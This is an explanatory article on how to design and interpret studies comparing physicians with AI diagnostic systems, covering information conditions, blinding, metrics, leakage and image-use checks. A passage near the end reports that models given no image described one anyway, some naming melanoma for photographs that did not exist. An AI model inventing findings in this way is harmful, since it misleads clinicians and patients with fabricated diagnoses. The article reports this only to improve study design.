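# How to design studies that compare physicians with AI diagnostic systems

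## What a physician-versus-model comparison measures

A diagnostic comparison study gives patients' cases to physicians and to an AI system and counts how often each reaches the correct diagnosis. The system may be an image reader trained on scans or photographs, or a large language model, which works from text and often images. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) pooled 83 studies of generative AI, most of them on models that are now old. It found no significant difference between the models and physicians in general, but expert physicians were 15.8 percentage points more accurate than the models. A pooled figure like this combines studies designed to answer quite different questions.

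A study must specify what information the physician and the model each receive before it can determine which diagnoses better. In a hypothetical case, both receive one photograph of a mole that is six millimetres across and slightly ragged on one side. The physician calls it benign and the model calls it melanoma. Both then learn that the patient is 58, that the mole has doubled in width since the spring, and that her mother had melanoma. The physician switches to melanoma, the model repeats its answer, and pathology confirms melanoma. The model did better with the photograph alone, but the two did equally well once they had the history.

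### What each side may see and consult

The information condition is the set of facts about the patient that a study gives to whoever is diagnosing, such as the image alone or the image with the full history. Image-only reading is common. A 2014 review, *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, found that readers had no clinical information about the individual patient in 37 of the studies it covered (73%). In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven UK radiologists looked for fractures in children with brittle bone disease, without any history or earlier images.

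Some imaging studies withhold the patient's history from the physicians who read the images. In *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (2023), Petrick, Chen and colleagues, scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, explain that this limits confounding and gives a study more statistical power to detect the effect of an AI aid. They also accept that physicians normally have the history, so the readings do not show how well physicians perform in practice. An image-only study can therefore test whether an aid helps, but it gives weak support to a claim that a model diagnoses better than physicians do.

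The resource condition is what the physician or model may consult besides the case, such as textbooks, web search or a language model. In *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023), clinicians listed possible diagnoses for each case. The correct diagnosis appeared among the first ten entries in 36.1% of cases when they worked unaided, 44.4% when they used search and 51.7% when they used a language model. A system that scored 45% would beat, roughly match or trail those clinicians, depending on which figure its developers chose for the comparison.

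A study can give physicians and the model the same case information and the same access to outside references. In *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025), nine clinicians and a model worked on 110 cases from the same structured patient records, and the clinicians had no outside references. Physicians in a clinic look things up, so a comparison on equal terms may not be realistic. Search is also hard to separate from AI. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), physicians could not use chatbots or search engines, partly because some search pages now show AI-written summaries.

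### Readers, reference panels and graders

A reader is a physician whose diagnoses the study compares with the model's. The reference standard is the diagnosis that counts as correct, and it comes from pathology, follow-up or an expert panel. A grader scores each answer against the reference standard and takes no other part in the study. Graders matter most when answers are free text, because somebody has to decide whether "dysplastic naevus" matches "atypical mole".

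The panel that decides the correct diagnosis should know more than the readers, and often does. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) describes ten radiologists who searched CT scans of the colon from 107 patients for polyps. A separate panel of experienced radiologists determined which patients had polyps by reading the scans together with the colonoscopy reports.

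One person should not hold two of these roles for the same case. A reader who sat on the panel that set the reference diagnosis has already seen the colonoscopy report. Even without such a report, she would be graded against a diagnosis she helped choose, while the model would be graded against other people's opinion. A reader who also grades knows which answer is hers. A panel member who grades may remember the argument behind the reference diagnosis and read it into a vague answer, or may reconsider the diagnosis after seeing a persuasive answer.

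The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document on software that marks suspicious areas in radiology images, recommends that companies fix their scoring rules before the evaluation starts and that clinicians who set the reference standard not serve as readers. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* kept these roles separate, with three readers who were not among the radiologists who had established which scans showed a torn aorta.

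Journals address the same problem through disclosure. The EQUATOR Network, in *The STARD reporting guideline for writing diagnostic accuracy study articles* (2015), asks authors to state whether the people reading the test knew the reference result and whether those setting the reference standard knew the test result. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, add or modify 18 items for AI studies. These guidelines make overlapping roles visible but do not prohibit them.

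### Who reads which case

Allocation determines which reader sees which case under which condition. In a crossed design, every reader reads every case under every condition, so each physician serves as their own control. According to the FDA, this design offers the greatest statistical power for a given number of cases.

A physician who diagnosed a mole with its history on Monday will remember it on Tuesday and won't judge the photograph alone afresh. Researchers therefore leave a washout, an interval between two readings of the same case meant to let the reader forget the first. The FDA recommends at least four weeks and asks for supporting data from anyone who chooses a different interval; Mallett and colleagues left two months. Researchers can also start half the cases under one condition and half under the other, then swap them in the second session, so that any effect of the session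 itself, such as practice or fatigue, cancels out.

In a separate-groups design, each reader works under only one condition. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either alone or with one of three formats of advice from the language model GPT-4. Nobody saw a case twice, so the study needed no washout period. The design's weakness is that one group may contain better radiologists, and only random assignment with many readers guards against that.

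Blinding means keeping people from knowing something that could sway their judgment. Readers should not know a patient's disease status or how common the disease is in the test set. Disease is often more common in test sets than in clinics, and the FDA warns that readers who realise this may change how they read. Graders should not know whether an answer came from a physician or a model, and researchers can check this by asking graders to guess the source.

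### How independence fails

Cross-contamination occurs when information from one condition, or from the model, reaches a person whose judgment should have been independent of it.

| Route | What gets through | Usual precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Same reader reads the same case twice | The first answer, or the history that came with it | Washout and balanced order, or separate groups |
| Reader sees the model's output | The model's diagnosis, inside an answer that should be the physician's own | Record the unaided answer first and lock it |
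| Reader helped set the reference standard | Pathology, follow-up or the panel's discussion | Different people in the two roles |
| Grader recognises the source | Length, layout or phrasing typical of a model | One common format for all answers |

A washout period only partly prevents AI output seen in one session from influencing a later unaided reading, but scheduling the unaided session first can rule this out. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays under four conditions, with at least a month between sessions. They always began without AI and ended with the condition in which boxes marked the suspected disease. The drawback of this fixed order is that any practice the radiologists gained along the way favours the later conditions.

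A model can diagnose a case correctly because the case was in its training data, a problem called memorisation. Takita and colleagues rated 76% of the studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, mainly because the test sets were small or the models' training data were unknown. *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies and 4,762 cases, also rates most of its studies at high risk, mainly because the diagnoses were already known.

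Spitzer and colleagues took their cases from a medical journal's picture quiz and tested whether GPT-4 had memorised them. They gave the model the beginning of each case description and asked it to continue. The continuations bore little resemblance to the real text, so the team concluded that the model had not memorised the cases. This test is good at catching word-for-word recall, but a model might still have learned which answer goes with which picture without being able to recite the description. Results on cases that have never been public are therefore safer evidence.

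### Measures of accuracy

Suppose 100 patients each have a suspicious mole, and pathology finds melanoma in 20 of them. A physician flags 16 of the 20 melanomas and 8 of the 80 harmless moles.

- Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test calls positive: 16/20, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test calls negative: 72/80, or 90%.

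The physician classifies 88 patients correctly. That total is not very informative by itself, since a physician who flagged nobody would still classify 80 correctly.

A model usually returns a score between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as melanoma. For example, a strict threshold might catch 12 melanomas with 4 false alarms, a middling one 16 with 8, and a lenient one 19 with 32. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, as described in *G4 & the balanced metric family* (Marra, 2024), plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at each threshold and joins the points. The area under the curve is 0.90 in this example. An area of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, and an area of 1 means that every melanoma scored higher than every harmless mole.

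A physician who answers yes or no supplies a single point on this plot, and averaging the points of several physicians can make them look worse than the model even when each is exactly as good. Suppose one cautious physician matches the model at its strict threshold (sensitivity 60%, specificity 95%) and another, who flags cases readily, matches it at its lenient threshold (sensitivity 95%, specificity 60%). Their average is 77.5% on both measures, but at that specificity the model's sensitivity is about 86%.

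Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing humans with AI reported averages of this sort. They re-analysed a well-known skin cancer study by fitting one summary curve to all 22 dermatologists. The area under the dermatologists' curve was 0.97, against 0.94 for the model, although the dermatologists' average had fallen below the model's curve. The size of this gap should not carry much weight, because they read the dermatologists' results off a printed figure by eye. It matters more that averaging understated the dermatologists' performance.

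The area under the curve can mislead too, particularly when physicians have to make up confidence scores that they never use at work. Mallett and colleagues examined five of their ten radiologists, who had read the scans with and without computer assistance. With assistance, three gained 21 or 22 points of sensitivity and lost 8 to 15 points of specificity, yet the area fell for two of those three. Most confidence scores were zero and false alarms were rare, so the software drew much of each curve where there were no data. Raising one reader's confidence scores for two false alarms from 40 and 50 to 70 increased the area from 0.84 to 0.96, even though the reader would have been more confident in the same mistakes.

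In other studies, the physician or model names the disease, usually in a ranked list of possible diagnoses. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the first diagnosis is correct, and top-k accuracy is the share in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k. If a physician puts the right diagnosis first for 55 of the 100 patients, and second or third for another 15, top-1 accuracy is 55% and top-3 accuracy is 70%. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, the same GPT-4 lists had a top-1 accuracy of 65% and a top-5 accuracy of 80%.

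A looser measure can also narrow the gap between physicians and a model. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested their company's product, Doctorina, against eight physicians on 150 synthetic consultations. Doctorina led by 25.0 points on top-1 accuracy, but by 12.3 points on a broader measure that also accepted the alternative diagnoses in the reference answer.

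### Against the model, or with it

Researchers can use all these measures to compare the model with physicians, or to compare physicians who have the model with physicians who do not. The second comparison measures what the model adds to physicians' work.

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested the language model GPT-5 alone, and physicians with and without its suggestions, on the same set of difficult kidney cases. The trial randomised 97 participants, three quarters of them nephrologists, to work with or without the suggestions. Top-3 accuracy was 37.2% without them, 57.5% with them, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The model therefore scored about 40 points higher than unaided physicians, but its suggestions improved physicians' results by about 20. Much of the difference arose because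 physicians often did not adopt correct suggestions. When a physician started out wrong and GPT-5 was right, the physician switched to the correct diagnosis in only 85 of 178 cases.

The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Participants in the AI group answered once before they saw any suggestion, and those first answers scored 25.4%, compared with 37.2% for the group that never had help. Their AI-assisted answers scored 32 points higher than their own first answers and 20 points higher than the other group's. Chance differences between the groups may explain some of the gap between the two baselines. Participants may also have put less effort into their first answers if they knew help was coming, a concern the FDA raises about before-and-after designs.

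*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compares the accuracy of 42 orthopaedic physicians on the same 40 cases before and after they reviewed suggestions from the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mean accuracy among the senior physicians rose from 58.67% to 83.33%. No group diagnosed the cases a second time without the model, so the study cannot show how much of that rise came from the suggestions.

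## Skin diagnosis from the image alone and with the patient's history

A dermatologist deciding whether a mole is dangerous normally knows the patient's age and how the mole has changed. Many AI systems get only a dermoscopic image, a magnified picture that shows structures just below the skin's surface. In *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings* (2026), Anriot, Yan and colleagues compared 652 physicians with three AI systems on 1,117 cases. Physicians with more than ten years' experience did best, but they had more information than the strongest model.

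The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* reports that every case included the patient's demographics, the history of the lesion, at least one ordinary photograph and one dermoscopic image. The researchers deliberately included rare and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of routine practice. The physicians completed 1,092 tests between March 2023 and August 2025, with some taking more than one. The main measure was accuracy across nine diagnostic categories.

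Two of the AI systems were versions of PanDerm, which was trained on more than two million skin images from 11 institutions, according to *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025). One received only the dermoscopic image, while the other also received the ordinary photographs and the recorded facts about the patient. The third system, an older image classifier, came last with 56.7%.

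| Who diagnosed | Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, under 1 year's experience | Images and history | 59.1% |
| All physicians | Images and history | 65.9% |
| Physicians, over 10 years' experience | Images and history | 74.2% |
| PanDerm, image-only version | Dermoscopic image | 72.2% |
| PanDerm, multimodal version | Images and patient data | 66.3% |

Anriot and colleagues conclude in their abstract (reproduced by Institut national du cancer, 2026) that the image-only PanDerm outperformed physicians with less than 3 years' experience, matched those with 3 to 10 years and did worse than those with more than 10. McNulty (2026), in *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis*, calls the middle result a statistical match. This means that the researchers detected no difference, which is weaker than showing that the two were equally accurate.

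The published figures for beginners look inconsistent. Smith (2026), in *Experienced Physicians Outperform AI Model in Skin Lesion Diagnoses*, gives 68.2% for physicians with less than three years' experience, but the average for all physicians was 65.9%. Both figures cannot be right if the more experienced physicians scored higher. The 68.2% probably excludes physicians in their first year, who scored 59.1%.

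The ranking changed when the question was only whether a lesion was benign or malignant. The image-only PanDerm had a balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.82, against 0.65 for physicians. It correctly identified 94% of benign lesions (its specificity), against 65% for physicians. *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Dermatology Times, 2026) attributes the difference to physicians accepting false alarms to avoid missing cancers. That explanation fits the most experienced physicians, who had the highest sensitivity of any group, but it fits the average physician less well. Physicians' balanced accuracy and specificity imply an average sensitivity of about 65%, lower than the roughly 70% implied for the model.

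### The four cells of a comparison

A study that tests physicians and a model, each with the image only and with the history, has four cells and allows five contrasts. Anriot and colleagues filled three of the cells, which is enough for two of the contrasts.

| Contrast | Calculation | Result for all physicians and PanDerm |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on the image alone | Model with image − physician with image | Unknown |
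| Gap with the history | Model with history − physician with history | 66.3 − 65.9 = +0.4 points |
| Physicians' gain from the history | Physician with history − physician with image | Unknown |
| Model's gain from the history | Model with history − model with image | 66.3 − 72.2 = −5.9 points |
| Difference between the gains | Model's gain − physicians' gain | Unknown |

There is no result for physicians given the dermoscopic image alone. The headline comparison, 74.2% for the most experienced physicians against 72.2% for PanDerm, is therefore between physicians who also had the patient's history and a model that had only the image. The physicians' two-point lead equals whatever the history added to their accuracy, minus whatever lead PanDerm had on images. These data can't show who read the images better. If the history added 5 points, the physicians would have scored 69.2% from the image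 alone and trailed PanDerm by 3 points, but if it added nothing, they read the images better than PanDerm did.

The study cannot show that experts read dermoscopic images better than PanDerm, or that the history helped the physicians, because no physician worked without the clinical context. Anriot and colleagues assume that it helped when they write, in a passage that McNulty quotes, "Unlike human readers who benefit from clinical context", and go on to say that the AI gained nothing from the extra data. The assumption is reasonable, and other studies support it, but this one did not test it. To show that physicians use a history better than PanDerm does, the study would have to compare how much each gained from it, and it did not measure the physicians' gain.

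The comparison is fairer when both the physicians and the AI have the patient's history, and it gives a different result. In that comparison, the multimodal PanDerm performed as well as the average physician but scored 7.9 points below the most experienced group.

The model's own loss of 5.9 points is also hard to attribute to the history, because two other things changed. The researchers used two versions of the model, and the multimodal version received ordinary photographs as well as patient data. They suspect the photographs caused the loss, because PanDerm had learned from close-ups, while many test photographs showed the lesion from further away with more around it. If they are right, the history may have done no harm. Running one version with the patient data but without the ordinary photographs would separate the effect of the history from that of the photographs.

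To fill the missing cell, a study would have to show some physicians only the dermoscopic image, without the ordinary photograph, because the image-only PanDerm did not have it. *Deep skin diseases diagnostic system with Dual-channel Image and Extracted Text* used this kind of design. It recruited 6,043 patients in late 2021 and had both its model and six doctors, who had taken no part in collecting the data, diagnose from images alone and from images with medical records.

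The difference between the gains is the hardest of the five contrasts to estimate because it combines the chance error of all four cells. If each cell holds 200 separate cases and accuracy is about 70%, the margin of error is about 9 points for a gap between two cells and about 13 points for the difference between two gains. Having the same readers and the model diagnose the same cases usually narrows both margins. A smaller gain also does not always mean poorer use of the history, because a physician or model that scores 90% without it has less room to improve than one that scores 60%.

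### An earlier study without the model's history cell

In *Man against machine* (2018), Haenssle and colleagues asked 58 dermatologists, 30 of them experts, for a yes-or-no classification of 100 dermoscopic images. The dermatologists worked first from dermoscopy alone and then with clinical information and ordinary photographs added. A convolutional neural network, the standard type of image classifier at the time, received only the dermoscopic images, so the study did not test how it would perform with the added information.

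With dermoscopy alone, the dermatologists had a mean sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. With the added information these rose to 88.9% and 75.7%, but only the change in specificity was statistically significant. When the researchers set the network to match the dermatologists' sensitivity, its specificity was 82.5% in both comparisons, which was 11.2 points higher than the dermatologists' when both had the same information and 6.8 points higher when the dermatologists had more. According to ecancer's *AI surpasses dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer*, the network detected 95% of melanomas when set to the dermatologists' original specificity of 71.3%.

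The main comparison was an area under the ROC curve of 0.86 for the network against 0.79 for the dermatologists, and it seems to have left out the clinical information. A reader who gives yes-or-no answers has only one point on the ROC plot. Joining that point to the bottom-left and top-right corners with straight lines gives an area equal to the mean of sensitivity and specificity. For the dermatologists using dermoscopy alone, that mean is (86.6% + 71.3%)/2, or 0.79, the published figure. With clinical information it is 0.82, which roughly halves the gap with the network. Straight lines also enclose less area than a smooth curve through the same point, so this method favours the network, whose area is measured under a full curve.

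We don't know how the network would have performed with the patient's history, so this study cannot compare the gains from the history either. Its diagonal comparison is still more informative than the PanDerm study's. The network was more specific than the dermatologists despite having less information, so extra information cannot explain its lead. In the PanDerm study, the side with more information performed better, and that information could be the whole reason.

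The dermatologists' gain from the history is a weaker result, because the same people saw both conditions in a fixed order and some of the improvement may come from practice or a second look. The gain also varies with experience, so a single average for all physicians would hide differences between groups. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* lists a similar two-step study with 64 dermatologists, whose sensitivity rose from 77.1% to 84.2% with the history while specificity stayed at about 69%. Beginners gained 13.5 points of sensitivity and lost 4.6 points of specificity, which suggests the history made them more willing to call a lesion malignant. Experts gained 4.5 points of sensitivity and lost no specificity.

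*Man against machine reloaded* (2020) used the same two steps with 96 dermatologists, who read 100 cases covering a wider range of skin lesions. Prospective studies, which collect cases as patients arrive, have since found smaller differences between dermatologists and AI. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 of them and found a sensitivity of 78.6% and a specificity of 75.2% for dermatologists, compared with 80.9% and 75.6% for AI. Most of these studies had a high risk of bias, mainly because they included only lesions that somebody already suspected.

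### What referral text adds to a model

The model's gain from the history is easier to study than the physicians', since a researcher can run a model twice without a washout period. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with inpatients in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Clinical Dermatology?* They collected 5,811 dermatology consultations with 46,405 photographs, and for 2,351 of the cases they also had another clinician's written request for the dermatologist's opinion. Five multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, proposed three diagnoses per case.

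All five models did better with the text. Top-3 accuracy rose from 24.7% to 38.9% for GPT-4.1, the strongest model, and from 4.1% to 27.5% for LLaVA-Med, a medical model. These models are now old, so their absolute scores matter little compared with the source of the gain.

Referral notes often contain a guess, such as "rash, possibly shingles". Jiang and colleagues labelled a note as leading if it proposed a skin diagnosis, and then analysed leading and non-leading cases separately. For GPT-4.1 the results were:

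| Referral text | Top-3 accuracy, image alone | Top-3 accuracy, image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes no diagnosis | 23.5% | 32.2% |
| Proposes a diagnosis | 23.1% | 46.6% |

Adding the text raised scores by about 9 points when it only described the patient and by about 23 points when it also proposed a diagnosis. However, the two rows contain different patients, because the researchers sorted the cases without editing the notes. Clinicians may propose a diagnosis more often when the case is easy, which could explain some of the difference. The nearly equal image-only scores are only partial evidence against that explanation, since a case can be hard to recognise from a photograph but easy to recognise from a history. A cleaner test would run the same patients with both the original notes and copies with the proposed diagnosis deleted.

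Some answers got worse even though accuracy rose on average. Out of every 100 cases with a non-leading note, GPT-4.1 was right on about 24 from the image alone. Adding the note turned about 8 of those into errors and corrected about 16 of the other 76, leaving 32 right. Jiang and colleagues report that harm from context reached 84% of cases for SkinGPT-4, a dermatology model. The figures add up only if this means 84% of the cases that the model had got right from the image alone, which were 1.9% of the total, so the harm affected fewer than 2 cases in 100.

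The reference standard was the diagnosis the hospital's dermatologist recorded at the end of the consultation, and that dermatologist would normally have read the request. If a mistaken guess in the request swayed both the dermatologist and the model, the model's wrong answer counted as correct. Pathology results would remove this problem for the patients who had a biopsy. The study also had no physician readers, so both physician cells are empty. Dermatologists graded a sample of the models' answers, but nobody diagnosed the cases from photographs alone.

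### Text written after the diagnosis

A referring clinician's guess is legitimate information because the dermatologist has it too, but text written after the diagnosis can give the model an answer that nobody had when the photograph was taken. Suppose a nurse photographs a mole on 3 March, a surgeon removes it on 10 March, and a pathologist reports melanoma on 17 March. On 20 March the dermatologist writes a letter that begins "history of melanoma". If a researcher exports the patient's record a year later and attaches it to the photograph, the model receives the diagnosis as part of the patient's history.

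Deleting the word "melanoma" is not enough. The record will also contain an appointment for a wider excision and a referral to an oncologist, and a model can work backwards from either. Some entries carry misleading dates. A clinic may add melanoma to the patient's problem list in late March and date it 3 March, when the patient first came in. The safer method is to cut the record at a fixed time:

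1. Choose a decision time for each case, at which the diagnosis was still open. For a mole this is usually the visit at which the clinic took the photograph.
2. Keep only the entries that staff had saved before that time. Filter on the time of saving, since the date on an entry may be the date of the visit it describes.
3. Recover the original version of any note that staff edited later. Leave out fields that the hospital overwrites, such as the problem list and billing codes, unless the system keeps their earlier contents.
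4. Mark every diagnosis that still appears in the text, including guesses by referring clinicians, and prepare a second version without them. Results from both versions show how much of the gain depends on somebody else's opinion.
5. Run the model on the text alone, and read the cases it gets right. A correct and very specific diagnosis from two lines about an itchy arm suggests a leak.

Physicians in the study should receive the same cut text as the model. Otherwise the leak is gone, but the comparison again runs diagonally.

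The cut does not remove every leak, because a person who knows the diagnosis may choose which facts to write down based on it. Someone who has just diagnosed a drug reaction, for example, is more likely to mention a new antibiotic and leave out an old knee injury. This may have happened in the hospital study. Jiang and colleagues also had a short version of the clinical context, which the dermatology team logged along with the presumed diagnosis. All five models scored higher with this version than with the original referral text, and GPT-4.1 rose from 38.9% to 43.2%. But dermatologists may simply write clearer summaries, and the two sets of cases were not identical.

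Even notes that were not classed as leading could hint at the diagnosis, because the researchers did not count a past skin diagnosis, or a medicine specific to one skin disease, as leading. A patient who already takes a drug prescribed only for psoriasis may well have psoriasis, and a model could infer this without the photograph.

Published teaching cases have the same weakness in a stronger form, because their writers already know the diagnosis. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduced CPC-Bench, a set of tests built from the case conferences of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a difficult case. One test removed the findings that the text explicitly reported as normal, such as "there was no lymphadenopathy", and top-1 accuracy fell by about 4 to 5 points on average. Some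 of this loss is expected, because normal findings properly rule diseases out. But they also reveal what a clinician thought worth checking, which can point towards the answer.

For CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues divided each case into events, such as the months at home before admission, and asked for a diagnosis after each one. OpenAI's o3 had the correct diagnosis in its top ten in 27% of cases after the first event, and accuracy had risen by 29 percentage points by the fifth. A study that supplies the whole record at once measures only the final accuracy, although a physician's most useful decisions may come much earlier.

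### Checking that the model uses the image

A model that receives a photograph and a history may answer from the history alone. CPC-Bench gives some idea of how well a model can do from text. Given the written case without images, o3 listed the correct diagnosis among its top ten in 84% of 377 cases and ranked it first in 60%. Given only the images and tables, it did so in 40% and 19% of the 356 cases that had any. The written cases sometimes report what a scan showed, so a model can have an image's main finding without seeing the image. Buckley and colleagues compared o3 with physicians on the written cases only.

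The same benchmark includes 1,021 of the journal's picture quizzes. The o3 model answered 82% of them correctly, but only 67% of the 230 questions that consisted of an image and "What is the diagnosis?" with no description of the patient. On that subset, it did better with skin images (76%) than with radiology (55%). The 82% and 67% come from different sets of questions, so the 15-point difference doesn't measure how much the descriptions helped. To measure that, the researchers would have to rerun the questions that have descriptions with the descriptions removed.

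The reverse experiment, removing the image and keeping the text, tests whether the image matters. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) did this with four leading models of late 2025 on six sets of questions, three of them medical. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. That ratio somewhat overstates how much the text contributes, because some answers would be right by chance. On questions with five options, guessing scores 20% on average, so a model that scores 60% with images would keep a third of its accuracy by guessing.

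In one study, researchers trained a small language model on the text of chest X-ray questions, with all the images removed. On questions it had not seen, and still without the images, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A study that used those questions to compare physicians with AI could report that a model reads X-rays better than radiologists when it cannot read X-rays at all.

How researchers remove the image affects the result. Asadi and colleagues found that scores fell markedly when they told a model that it had no image and should guess. When they left the image out without comment, the models usually described one as though they had received it. Gemini 3 Pro often named serious diseases, including melanoma, when asked to diagnose skin photographs that did not exist. A failed upload in a diagnostic study could therefore pass unnoticed, and the grader would score the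 answer like any other. Researchers should log which files each model received.

Replacing an image with a blank or meaningless one may not show whether a model relied on the original. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, asked models yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Neither removing the X-ray nor replacing it with visual noise showed whether Gemma-4-26B had relied on it. Without the X-ray, Gemma declined to answer any question about whether a finding was present. With noise, it answered "no" whenever it answered at all.

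A more direct test replaced the X-ray with another patient's and left the question unchanged. In one run the new X-ray agreed with the original on the finding in question, and in another it disagreed. A model that uses the image should change its answer mostly when the finding changes. Gemma changed 53.6% of its correct answers when the finding differed and 22.3% when it was the same, so it was using the image, though not reliably. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed 15.0% and 13.6%, so its answers hardly depended on the finding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

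The audit also shows why a high score alone is weak evidence. A language model that received only the question text scored 91.8% on a group of questions in which every finding was present, because it nearly always answered "yes". Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases scored 86.0% and 82.0%, compared with 50.0–73.0% for the AI systems.

For a skin study with histories, the equivalent check takes four runs on the same cases: image with history, history alone, image alone, and history with another patient's image. If a model scores 70% with both and 68% with the history alone, the photographs add very little, and it would be wrong to claim that the model diagnoses skin disease from photographs. The swapped run shows whether the image influences individual answers, but not how much it should, since a good diagnostician might reasonably trust a strong history over a puzzling photograph.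 Giving physicians some of the swapped cases would provide a standard for that. Jiang and colleagues ran their models with images and with images plus text, but not with text alone, so their results do not show whether the models still used the photographs once they had the notes.

Each model needs to be tested with and without the images, on the cases that the study will use. In *PathoJev* (2026), a report on models that read pathology images, removing the images from one set of questions lowered the smaller model's score from 94.6% to 62.1%, but the larger model's only from 95.1% to 86.2%. On 90 questions built around patient descriptions, the smaller model scored 25.6% with images and 28.9% without, a difference of three questions, so there was no sign that the images helped.

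Researchers can remove the history in the same way. *IMCBench* (2026), a study of medical conversations about an image, removed the image and the patient's history in turn. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety ratings fell by an average of 0.18 without the image and 0.23 without the history, with overlapping margins of error. The simulated patient could still describe the problem in everyday words, so the 0.18 drop measures what the image adds to a description. Researchers who remove a source of information need to report what remaining information could replace it.

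### Whether both sides should get the same information

The argument for giving a physician and a model the same information is that it isolates skill. If both have the same photograph and history, any difference in accuracy must come from how they use them. Otherwise, the result depends partly on what information the researchers chose to give each. The FDA scientists defend image-only reading on similar grounds.

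By contrast, *The Use of Artificial Intelligence for Skin Cancer Detection in Asia*, a systematic review, notes that dermatologists can normally take a history, consult records and look for associated signs, and argues that success on images may not reflect a model's overall diagnostic ability. The developers of the dual-channel skin system go further and call image-only contests unfair to doctors. Physicians learned to read images together with a history, so a test without one may measure how well they cope with an unfamiliar task. On this view, a study should give physicians the information they have at work and, ideally, let them examine the patient in person.

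The argument for giving physicians the information they normally have is strong when the claim is about practice. A hospital that wants to know whether an image-only product can replace a dermatologist's opinion needs to compare the product as sold with dermatologists working as they normally do. In the PanDerm study, the most experienced physicians were two points ahead on the nine-way diagnosis, and for this purpose it doesn't matter whether their skill at reading images or their access to the history explains the lead. But the result applies only to that product and setting, and it goes out of date once the developer adds a field for the patient's history. The information physicians normally have also varies. A dermatologist in a clinic can question the patient, while one who answers hospital requests remotely may have only three photographs and a misleading sentence about the case.

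Even when physicians and an AI system receive the same information, they may not be able to use it equally well. PanDerm was given photographs taken from a distance, a kind it had not trained on but that a physician would have had no trouble with. The multimodal version's poor result could be due more to this mismatch with its training data than to a general inability to combine images with a history.

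Testing physicians and the AI both with the image alone and with the history answers both questions, and mostly requires one more group of readers. If a study has room for only one comparison, giving both sides the full history is usually better. This removes the difference in information without making physicians work in a way they never do. It also makes the image check and the cut-off date essential, since a model with the whole record has far more chances to find the answer in the text.

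## A chest X-ray experiment that crossed AI output with clinical history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients, with or without the patient's history and with or without an AI system's predictions. Some readings therefore used the image alone. The PanDerm study had no such condition for its physicians, so it could not measure what the history added to their accuracy. The AI in the X-ray experiment worked only from the image, so there is still no result for a model with the history. The team used three designs because no single one could both rule out effects of memory and show how a radiologist's judgment of one patient changes.

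### Four conditions and three designs

Radiologists saw the X-ray under four conditions: alone, with the clinical history, with the AI predictions, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI system, CheXpert, had been trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and gave a probability for each of several abnormalities. Radiologists gave their own probabilities on a slider and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings chosen in advance: airspace opacity (a patch where something other than air fills the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

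Five chest specialists from Mount Sinai hospital set the reference standard. Each read all 324 cases with the clinical history, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%.

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read | Gap before seeing a patient again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-repeat | 159 | 60 patients once, 15 under each condition | No patient came back |
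| Four-session | 33 | 60 patients under all four conditions | At least two weeks |
| AI-second | 35 | 50 patients without AI, then the same 50 with it | None, all in one session |

In the no-repeat design, each radiologist went through the four conditions in random order and assessed 15 new patients in each. Radiologists still serve as their own controls, and remembering a case can't affect later judgments because no case is repeated. But no radiologist judged the same patient both with and without AI, so the design can't show how a particular judgment changed.

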